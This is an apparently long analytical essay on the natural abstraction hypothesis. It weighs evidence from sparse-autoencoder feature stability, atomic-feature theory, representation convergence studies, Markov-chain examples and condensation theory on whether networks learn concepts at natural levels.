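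Tidy dictionaries are also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a dictionary's loss and size affect which features it learns. If a Matryoshka dictionary contains "animal", "dog" and "terrier" in that order, its loss rewards putting broad features first. If an ordinary dictionary has six neat features for colours and shapes, it may have been too small to hold all nine colour-shape combinations. A supporter of the hypothesis who dismisses "blue square" as an artefact of the sparsity penalty cannot treat "blue" and "square" as the network's own concepts merely because a dictionary contains them.

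But the loss does not explain why a feature concerns Germany or the letter S in particular. That has to come from the activations, and so from the network and the text it processes. The loss mainly affects which of the available distinctions get their own feature and how the dictionary combines them. Dictionaries are therefore better evidence that a network has information about a concept than that it represents the concept at a particular level.

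Comparisons with a baseline could help separate the two influences. Zhang and colleagues test whether parent and child features have related directions by comparing real families of words with families whose members they assigned at random. They fix their measure on one set of families before applying it to others. If the directions are more closely related in real families, the method alone is unlikely to have produced the relationship, because it treats both kinds of family the same way.

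The experiment on "short" gives more direct evidence about a level, because it showed that the model uses the general information even where the general feature does not activate. But the researchers had to choose "starts with S" before they could train a probe for it. A probe can confirm that a network uses a concept at a level someone has already thought of, but not that the network relies on this level more than on untested ones.

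## Features that recur across dictionaries, seeds and models

If a level of concepts belongs to the network, different dictionaries trained on that network should find the same level. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between training runs as a minimum requirement, because runs that return different features cannot all be recovering the network's true ones. But agreement isn't sufficient. The sparsity penalty favours a combined "blue square" feature whatever the starting weights, so two runs could both learn that feature even if the network represents only "blue" and "square".

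### Two runs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For one feedforward block of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them.

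A dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up features across dictionaries. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Most pairs were either close matches or largely unrelated features, which they call orphans. The 30% of features that were shared is far above chance, since two random directions in Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

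Orphans can still be meaningful. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short strings inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. The first feature's description predicted fairly well where it would be active, so the second run had apparently failed to learn an interpretable feature.

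The overlap also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. In Pythia, it fell as dictionaries grew or had more features active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries that penalise the sum of feature strengths agreed more than those that keep only the *k* strongest features, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work on smaller penalised dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and almost none at *k* = 256. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports closer agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B after a change to the training method, so some of the disagreement comes from dictionary training rather than the network.

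A rough check using Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia, each with 32,768 features, indicates that some features recur much more reliably than others. Two of the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. If the overlap were low simply because the network has more features than a dictionary can hold and each run picks some at random, every feature would have the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run. Only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would then be missing from all eight other runs, but the actual figure was about 35%. The 42% and 35% figures would both fit, for example, a core of 38% that every run finds plus a remainder with a 7% chance of appearing in any other run, though many other mixtures would fit too.

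The core of recurring features seems to depend on what the network has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares dictionaries for the trained GPT-2 with dictionaries for a copy with random weights. A large set of features recurred across seeds for the trained network, but a far smaller share did for the random copy.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of the features a network uses. This counts against treating any one dictionary as canonical, but it does little to decide between the three readings of the hypothesis. As with feature splitting, the result comes from only one network, so it cannot test whether similar learners settle at the same levels. The 30% figure also doesn't show whether the orphans in two runs differ in level or only in topic.

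### Atoms and the recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network does have a fixed set of basic features, and work out what dictionaries should then look like. Their postulate is that the network's vector for any text *x* is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here *a*₁ to *a*_*M* are the atomic directions, and *z*_*i*(*x*) ≥ 0 is the strength of atom *i* in the text. At most *K* strengths are above zero for any text, and the directions differ enough that we can work out the strengths from the vector.

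They prove that, under a further condition, the atoms form the only efficient dictionary. Any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly needs at least *K* active features for some text. If it also has fewer than *M* entries, it needs at least 2*K*.

This does not apply to the coloured shapes, because they break the further condition that every set of *K* atoms must occur together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. Nothing is both blue and red, and every blue square has "blue" and "square" in equal strength. A dictionary of nine combinations therefore needs only one active feature, while a dictionary of six properties needs two. If the strengths varied independently, blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and no single direction could reconstruct them all. Parent and child concepts also break the condition, because a text about terriers is always about dogs.

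Actual dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, and they make errors. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let *p*_*i* be the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the *m* most common. For suitable data, a dictionary of size *m* recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

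where *C* is a constant, provided that its loss is close to the minimum and it allows the right number of active features. *T*(*m*) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so rarer atoms pass the test and the common ones continue to pass. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an abstract that sets out the same argument, calls this the stability principle.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size *m*. It would then cover less than six times as many atoms in a dictionary 32 times as large. Peng and colleagues' simulated dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

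The theory leads to a different expectation from feature splitting. A common, broad feature should stay in the dictionary as narrower ones join it. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary has features at every level of a hierarchy, such as both "pet" and "dog".

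The abstract adds a fourth prediction, that dictionaries for different embedding models will share features. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for searching or comparing texts.

### What survives as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each model, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They kept the *k* largest strengths, raising *k* from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

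A feature can have a matching direction in a larger dictionary and still have split into features at a finer level. Suppose a small dictionary covers the hue circle with 32 directions and a large one covers it with 315. Each of the 32 has an almost identical direction in the larger dictionary, so all of them count as persistent. But each matching direction covers only about a tenth of the original arc, because every feature has split.

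Comparing when the features are active is more informative. If a narrow feature is active on some of a broad feature's texts and on no others, and both features are rare and simply on or off, the correlation between them is roughly the square root of the share of texts that the narrow feature covers. To pass a threshold of 0.7, the narrow feature must therefore cover at least about half of the broad feature's texts. A "terrier" feature would not cover that much of a "dog" feature's texts. On this test, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted. Many features therefore kept much of their breadth, although a feature could lose up to half of it and still count as a match.

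Evidence on the prediction about training data comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the shared fraction was at most 15% and typically about 1%.

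They also tried a stricter count, which excludes a pair if either feature has another possible partner above 0.7. The range barely changed and was now 25% to 57%. For two sets of 32 directions on the hue circle, this count would exclude every pair, because each direction would have about eight possible partners. Most of the shared features therefore seem well separated from their neighbours, which supports the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete.

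The test of hierarchies used words grouped by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by genus, family and so on. At every level, average recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. But some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes. The following figures show how much of each group of words the best Gemini feature for "starts with A" caught:

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
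|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the intermediate size, separate features had taken over most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had features for these groups and a general one for words starting with "a".

Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one learns a direction close to "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can represent each atom separately, but a text about dogs then needs two active features instead of one. If the dictionary allows too few active features, it may keep the combinations however large it is. When Peng and colleagues set *k* to 128 at every size, the dip for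 A disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features.

Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador" does not contradict this, because it assumes a penalty on the strengths. A dictionary that keeps the *k* largest strengths incurs no extra penalty for using both. But someone still has to choose *k*, and the theory requires the network's own *K*, which nobody knows. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, agreement almost disappeared at *k* = 256, which suggests that setting *k* too high can also be harmful.

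These results favour the many-level reading. The largest Gemini dictionary has features for food, potatoes and hash browns, and many broad features remain as narrower ones appear. If all natural abstractions were at one level, it would be hard to explain why features persist at several.

Features that match across embedding models also aren't limited to one level. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had about 11,000 pairs of features whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more, or 8% of each dictionary. At a threshold of 0.5, there were about 27,000 pairs, or 21%. The matches range from trade tariffs and protectionism to species of milkvetch, a group of flowering plants.

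Peng and colleagues speculate that larger models learn more of a common stock of atoms, which would be close to the capacity-dependent reading. They compared only two models, and testing the idea would require many models of known sizes.

Their evidence also comes only from embedding models, and they name the activations inside language models as a natural next step. In a related result, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in the early layers of a network that processes molecules, more than 80% of a small dictionary's features matched a feature in a larger dictionary with a similarity above 0.9.

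### Comparing stability across seeds and sizes

Paulo and Belrose's low overlap and Peng and colleagues' persistent features can both be real. If a dictionary contains a reliable core and a growing remainder that varies from run to run, the percentage of shared features can fall while their number rises. Peng and colleagues' comparison of seeds for Gemini shows this pattern:

| Dictionary size | Shared with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
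|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As dictionaries grew, the share of features that recurred with another seed fell from 92% to 54%, but the number of recurring features increased 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the percentages that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow.

These totals do not show whether the same features pass both tests. At 32,768 features, the share that passes both could be anything from 3% to 48.5%. To find out, one would sort the features of a single dictionary by both tests at once. The results could look like either of these, among many other possibilities:

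| Features of the 32,768 dictionary | If the overlap is as large as possible | If the tests are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 48.5% | 26.4% |
| Recur only with another seed | 6.0% | 28.1% |
| Recur only in larger dictionaries | 0% | 22.1% |
| Pass neither | 45.5% | 23.4% |

A result near the middle column would indicate a core that depends on neither the seed nor the size. There is reason to expect a large overlap, because larger dictionaries also start from different random weights, so a feature that appears in all of them has already recurred despite a change of seed. Frequency also seems to matter. In the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was active on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The pattern was less consistent in Pythia, where many orphans were active more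 often than features that all nine runs shared.

Recurrence across seeds is also partly predictable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from a single training run to predict which features will recur. These statistics rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

To learn about levels, researchers would also need to record how broad each recurring feature is. A mix of broad and narrow features would support the many-level reading. If nearly all are broad, that wouldn't establish broad concepts as the network's canonical level, because the method alone could produce this result: dictionaries recover common features more easily, and broad concepts tend to be common.

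### Another meaning of "stability"

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) also look for basic units in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They define these units, which they call atoms, as directions that can rebuild every activation vector, with only a few active at a time and almost no overlap between any two. They require atoms to be stable, but by "stable" they do not mean that the atoms recur.

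Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an angle defined so that the atoms are as close to perpendicular as possible. They don't use ordinary angles because stretching or skewing a network's internal vectors changes those angles, but leaves every prediction unchanged if the output weights are adjusted to compensate.

They judge units by two criteria. Faithfulness, *R*², is the share of variation in the activations that the units can reconstruct. Stability, *q*\*, is roughly the share of units that one can reliably tell apart when only a few are active.

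| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from existing dictionaries | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Proposed atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The atoms come from dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in these dictionaries is active only above a threshold, and Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this design can identify the atoms.

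High scores on both criteria show that a set of units is nearly complete and that its members are easy to distinguish, but not that the set is unique. For example, the two rival descriptions of the particles on a line are both complete and both use perpendicular directions. Training with several seeds would test uniqueness more directly.

Hu and colleagues identified atoms reliably only when the dictionary was large enough for the data, and they explain that more data contain more atoms. They also define atoms relative to a particular collection of activations. A network could therefore have different atoms for different collections of text, so near-perfect scores on one collection give little reason to prefer any of the three readings.

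### Which neighbours networks agree on

Researchers can also compare networks without dictionaries. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. If so, the similarity might be greater for broad distinctions than for fine ones, or the reverse.

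In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested the hypothesis on 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They compared global measures of similarity between the models, which are based on how all the items are arranged, with local measures, which are based on which items are close together. One local measure is how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

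Raw scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance on many global measures, and deeper networks provide more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the texts so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. With τ as the score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

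$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

After this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. The distances between neighbours still differed across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other.

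*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison changed both the scale and the kind of agreement being measured, so it does not establish that networks agree about fine distinctions but not broad ones. The local measure used only which items were neighbours, while the global measures also depended on numerical similarities or distances. The paper therefore tests agreement about neighbours and agreement about numerical values at both scales.

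To compare models at the global scale, You and colleagues linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects every item. They then counted the links that two trees shared. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell at both the local and global scales. At one setting, a link gets about 39% of its full weight if its lengths in the two models differ by 10%. The local score then fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%.

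The tree is only partly a global measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so with 1,024 items, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are of this kind. This may help explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores were so closely correlated, at 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

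Neither study measures the level of a network's concepts. A network with features for terriers and spaniels but none for dogs could place the two breeds close together, and so could a network with a general "dog" feature. The two networks would then agree on neighbours while having concepts at different levels. The results support the idea that networks pick up many of the same similarities in the world, which all three readings predict. The rise in agreement with capability does not specifically support the capacity-dependent reading, since small models may agree less simply because they represent the items less accurately.

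## Gases and computers: the reply that abstractions exist at many scales

Dictionaries find both broad and narrow features in the same network, and many of the broad ones remain when narrower ones appear. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that this is to be expected, because most things have good descriptions at more than one level. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a computer. Tracking only the voltages at various points in its chips predicts what the machine will do almost as well as following every electron, with far fewer variables. One can also ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit, and the existence of voltages doesn't count against that description.

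A gas can similarly be described by the position and velocity of every molecule, or by only its energy, volume and number of molecules. A learner with concepts for both molecules and energy would know more about gases than a learner with only one of them.

The reply fits the many-level reading, but it could make the hypothesis too easy to defend. If every level is acceptable, no experiment about levels can count against the hypothesis. Whether it still rules anything out depends on why the world would have some levels and not others.

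### What survives a chain of noisy steps

Wentworth's early answer was the telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, where each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Nested shells around an object are a spatial example, because any effect the inside has on the outside must pass through every shell in turn.

Each step can lose information about *X*₀ but cannot restore any. The amount left therefore falls or stays the same, and since it cannot go below zero, it must level off. Far enough along the chain, each further step loses almost nothing, so whatever information is still there passes from step to step almost perfectly. In the formal version that Chan, Lang and Jenner prove, there are summaries *f*ₙ such that

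$$P(X_0 \mid X_n) = P(X_0 \mid f_n(X_n))$$

for every *n*, and the summaries settle down to a fixed variable as *n* grows. The equation means that the summary is as good as the whole of *X*ₙ for working out how the chain began. In a sealed gas, collisions soon scramble the details of the molecules' motion, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same, so these are what a late observer can still use.

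The theorem describes what information remains in the limit. Levels depend on what happens before the limit, particularly on whether some kinds of information disappear clearly faster than others.

### A cat with eight rooms

Here is an invented example. A cat lives in two houses, each with two floors and two rooms on each floor. Every minute, it does one of four things:

- It stays where it is, with probability 62.4875%.
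- It moves to the other room on the same floor, with probability 32.4875%.
- It moves to the other floor of the same house, with probability 4.975%, and is equally likely to enter either room.
- It crosses to the other house, with probability 0.05%, and is equally likely to enter any of the four rooms.

The table of probabilities for moving between the eight rooms has eight eigenvalues, numbers that give the share of a pattern that survives one step. They are 1, 0.999, 0.9 (twice) and 0.3 (four times). The 1 reflects the fact that the cat is always somewhere, which tells us nothing. The 0.999 belongs to the split between the houses, the two 0.9s to the split between floors in each house, and the four 0.3s to the split between rooms on each floor. To find how strongly the cat's earlier position on one of these splits correlates with its position *n* minutes later, raise the eigenvalue to the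 power *n*:

| Split | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Floors | 0.9 | 0.59 | under 0.0001 |
| Rooms | 0.3 | 0.002 | effectively 0 |

If you know where the cat was five minutes ago, you can be almost certain which house it is in now, and a guess that it is still on the same floor will be right about 80% of the time. Your guess about the room will be hardly better than a coin flip. So after five minutes it is worth distinguishing four groups of rooms, one for each floor, but after 100 minutes only two, one for each house.

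Three groups are never the right number in this example, because they would separate the floors of one house but not the other. The floors mix equally fast in both houses, so an observer has reason to separate both pairs or neither. Five groups fail for the same reason, since they would separate the rooms on only one floor. Both results depend on the symmetry of the example. If one house had a steep staircase that gave its floors an eigenvalue of 0.99, they would keep a correlation of 0.61 after 50 minutes, while the other house's floors would keep 0.005. Three groups would then be right, but each would still be a floor or a whole house.

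The cat's habits determine which groupings are available, but their usefulness depends on the observer's distance in time. The exact distance often doesn't matter. Between 44 and 105 minutes, the correlation is at least 0.9 for houses and below 0.01 for floors, so observers anywhere in that range would settle on houses. Floors have a much narrower range, from the fourth minute to the sixth, in which their correlation is above 0.5 and the one for rooms is below 0.01.

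Taken strictly, the telephone theorem does not identify any of these levels. After 10,000 minutes, or about a week, even the correlation for houses has fallen to 0.00005, and in the limit no correlation remains. The levels come from the large gaps between the eigenvalues, and the theorem doesn't imply that such gaps exist.

### A corridor without levels

The cat could instead live in a circular corridor of 360 rooms. Each minute it stays put with probability one half, and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring rooms. The eigenvalues begin 1, 0.99992, 0.99970, 0.99931 and 0.99878, and each one after the first occurs twice. The patterns for the last four fade at rates in the proportions 1, 4, 9 and 16. In the two houses, the split between floors fades about 105 times as fast as the split between houses, and the split between rooms fades about 11 times as fast as the split between floors.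 In the corridor, the ratio between successive rates starts at 4, falls to 2.25 and then 1.78, and keeps shrinking towards 1.

The cat's position becomes uncertain by about √(*n*/2) rooms after *n* minutes, which is 10 rooms after 200 minutes and 20 after 800. If an observer divides the corridor into arcs about as wide as this uncertainty, she will use 36 arcs at 200 minutes, 18 at 800, and every number in between at some point along the way. She can also put the boundaries anywhere, as with the circle of hues, so no particular group of rooms is a natural concept.

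The reply that abstractions exist at many scales therefore works only where the world resembles the houses. Both kinds of system exist. In a magnet near its critical temperature, for example, large magnetic regions contain smaller islands of the same shapes, and the pattern is the same at every size.

### Attaching each concept to what it is about

The theory of natural latents requires someone to first divide the observations into parts. One variable then has to meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions across all of those parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows many hidden variables at once and gives each one a scope, which is the set of observations it is needed for.

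*Elementary Condensation*, a 2026 introduction by Jan Kirchner, illustrates this with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then "cat" or "dog", or else "hammer" or "saw". To answer a question about some of the words, you must read every variable whose scope includes at least one of them, and the cost is the number of bits you read. Here are three ways to file the information, and what each charges for a question about the first two words:

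- If you file the topic under all three words, and each word's remaining bit under that word alone, the question costs 3 bits. This is exactly how much information the two words contain.
- If you store each word separately, it costs 4 bits, because you read the topic twice.
- If you file the topic under the second and third words only, it again costs 4 bits, because the first word needs its own copy of the topic.

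A perfect condensation is a scheme that meets the minimum for every possible question. Ordinary data compression instead minimises the total length of the code, even if one has to unpack all of it to answer a simple question. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the advantage of condensation as local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

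Eisenstat's main result is a correspondence theorem. If two schemes both come close to the minimum for every question, then for any scope, the variables filed there or at a wider scope containing it have about the same total information in both schemes. The schemes may distribute that information differently among the levels.

Condensation also avoids having to choose between comparing kennels and comparing animals, which was a problem for natural latents. It files the species under all four animals and each breed under the two animals in its kennel. The solution therefore includes both levels, and every question can be answered by reading exactly the minimum amount of information.

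But a difference in level becomes a difference in scope only when the observations include several things that share the coarse property but not the fine one. The breed has a narrower scope than the species only because fewer of the animals share it. If there were just one animal, "dog" and "short-haired dog" would have the same scope, and condensation would give no reason to store them separately.

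Someone also has to choose the observations. In his review, *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski points out that dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual framework, and he suggests treating the variables as questions that matter to us. In *Elementary Condensation*, the observations are the positions of words in a passage. This choice worked for the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time there was a" tends to occupy the same positions. The method found nothing in passages cut at random from the web, where a position has no fixed role. Kirchner suggests that grammatical units might work better there.

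Some systems have no perfect condensation. One example is two fair coins and a lamp that lights up when they match. Any two of these three observations are independent, and any two determine the third. Answering every question with the minimum retrieval would require 1 bit filed under exactly each pair, for a total of 3 bits, but the whole system contains only 2. Demski explains that such cases can rule out even an approximately perfect condensation, and adds that the theory counts only the effort of retrieving information, not of computing with it.

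### When learners can translate but do not match

In his 2026 post *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers how closely the variables of two nearly perfect schemes must match. The answer depends on whether their scopes are well separated, meaning that for any two scopes (ignoring those with a single observation), one includes more than some fixed number of observations that the other lacks.

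If both schemes are well separated, he expects their variables to match one to one. If only one is, each of its variables should match a group of variables in the other. If neither is, a small set of variables in one scheme still determines each variable in the other. He says theorems like these are provable, but the post only sketches the reasoning.

His example of a system without separate scales is a random walk. Suppose a walker takes 100 steps, each one unit left or right. One learner records the walker's position after 50 steps, then after 25 and 75, and so on. Another starts with the position after 45 steps and divides the rest in its own way. Both schemes explain all the dependence between the observations, because the walker's future depends only on its present position. But the learners record positions at different times, so they need not share any variables. Still, a few of one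 learner's variables are enough to estimate any one of the other's well.

This result is useful for translating between minds, but it is weaker than claim 1b, which says that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. The learners would understand each other without having the same concepts. Eisenstat is unsure whether this is the best possible result for a random walk, and whether anything like it holds for a magnet at its critical temperature.

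Intermediate cases are difficult too. Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, with one variable for its rough position and others for its branches. If each branch is much smaller than the tree, one can work out the tree's position without looking at any one branch. But if a branch makes up much of the tree, leaving it out changes the estimate of the tree's shape, and it is hard to say which information belongs to the tree and which to the branch.

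Kirchner has scored features from small language models by how much they reduce the effort of answering questions. One test used artificial data with eight observations and seven yes-or-no facts arranged as a tree: one about all eight, two about the halves and four about neighbouring pairs. Features from a dictionary achieved 86% of the largest possible reduction. In another test, GPT-2 Small had to recognise when the first word of a prompt, drawn from a pool of 50, appeared again. Principal component analysis scored better than the dictionary here. Its features each covered about a fifth of the pool, while the dictionary's best features each stood for one word, such as "gym" or "pen".

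If all 50 words are equally likely, identifying one takes 5.6 bits. Four features that each respond to a single word supply only about 0.56 bits, because they are usually all off. Four independent features that each cover a fifth of the words could supply up to 2.9 bits.

Kirchner interprets the single-word features as feature splitting, in which the dictionary breaks one of the network's variables, with 50 values, into pieces that all have the same scope. *Elementary Condensation* predicts that other families of split features will also share a scope. If so, researchers could check whether a large dictionary had found variables at new scopes or had only split an old one. The check would miss some real differences in level, since "dog" and "terrier" can have the same scope. Kirchner has not tested the correspondence theorem itself, which would require checking whether separately trained dictionaries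 with good scores agree.

### What the many-level reading forbids

The cat's eight rooms can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Depending on the distance, an observer has reason to use one of four: eight rooms, four floors, two houses, or no division. Allowing several levels is therefore very different from allowing any grouping.

The many-level reading rules out a continuum of blended abstractions, such as the mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature. A reply in the comments under *Abstractions are not Natural* applies this even to weaker agents, which use only some of the natural abstractions but should not use a continuum of them.

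The reading also implies that capable learners won't settle between levels. Suppose a learner sorts the rooms into two groups of four, but puts three rooms from the first house together with one from the second. After 100 minutes, the correlation for this grouping is 0.23, compared with 0.90 for the houses. Any improvement in the learner's long-range predictions should push it towards grouping the rooms by house, whereas in the corridor nothing would push it towards any particular boundaries.

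The hypothesis permits some concepts that cut across each other. The rows and columns of Wentworth's six clumps cross, and he accepts both. "Upstairs in either house" cuts across "first house", and both are useful at short range. Evidence against the hypothesis would be two learners who predict the same things equally well from groupings that cross, where neither has any use for the other's grouping. That can't happen with the cat after 100 minutes, because only the split between houses still carries any information. If it happened often in real systems, the world would not have the structure that the hypothesis describes.

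A defender could avoid this result by declaring afterwards that both groupings were natural. To prevent this, researchers would have to identify the levels before looking inside any network. They could measure how fast different distinctions fade in the data, predict levels where there are large gaps between the rates, and then check whether networks have concepts at those levels.

It is also unclear which learners the hypothesis covers. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's guess at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which can be read in many ways. They also mention work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups. These networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. This looks like a counterexample,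 but a defender can answer that the networks were too narrow for the hypothesis to cover them.

The comments under *Abstractions are not Natural* show how this answer could become circular. One commenter says that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals and constraints don't converge. The commenter then limits the test to systems with fairly general-purpose capabilities, and says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all natural abstractions. If researchers measured generality that way, they would automatically exclude any system that lacked the expected concepts. They need a separate measure of capability, such as how well a system predicts or acts across many tasks.

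### Senses and goals

Even where the world has separate levels, a learner's senses could determine which ones it finds. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first would form the concept "blue".

A commenter replying under the post accepts that different senses make convergence harder, but argues that capable systems can overcome this. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could detect them. Another commenter mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak through her other senses. These examples support claim 1c, that general learners *can* acquire the same concepts, but they do not show that learners with different senses will normally use the same level. For example, someone whose only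 instrument showed which house the cat was in would have no concept of floors until she found a reason to build a better instrument.

The post's argument about goals uses a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square under it. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second of "rim" and "middle". They see the same board with the same senses and have equal capacity, but each player's concepts pick out regions that overlap both of the other's.

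The game is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The board starts in a random configuration, so no square carries information about any other. It therefore has no structure of its own to summarise, and the hypothesis predicts no shared concepts. One commenter observes that the situation changes if both players use the same board, because each must then understand the other's aims to predict what will happen. Still, the game shows that goals can supply concepts that the environment does not, so finding a concept in a network does not prove that it is natural.

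Alex Altair, who discussed the argument with the post's author, suggested measuring how much a system's goals affect its concepts. Small changes in goals might produce only small changes in concepts, and large changes in concepts might require enormously different goals. Such an experiment could also test whether natural abstractions are discrete, with gaps between them. If they are, gradually changing the goals should leave most concepts exactly as they were and occasionally replace one with another, whereas if they form a continuum, the concepts should change gradually too.

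### Does the gas choose its own description?

Wentworth answers such objections by arguing that the important facts are about the system and not about any mind, a position he called "territory first" in 2025. A gas keeps its energy and soon loses the details of its molecules' motion, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence observes it.

Critics who draw on the philosophy of physics doubt that even a gas is so independent of its observers. To calculate a gas's entropy, for example, physicists count the microscopic states that fit its large-scale description. The possible states form a continuum, so physicists must first divide it into cells, and in classical physics nothing about the molecules determines the size of the cells. If physicists use no cells and follow the exact probabilities, the entropy never increases.

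This objection is stronger for entropy than for energy. In the textbook case of an ideal gas, halving the size of the cells adds the same amount to the entropy of every state with the same number of molecules, so comparisons between those states do not change. The energy of a sealed gas doesn't depend on the cells. Wentworth's example therefore holds, but only for observers who wait long enough. Someone who acts within a fraction of a second can also use differences in pressure across the room. The gas determines what information is available at each moment, while the observer's speed and interests determine which moment matters, as with the cat.

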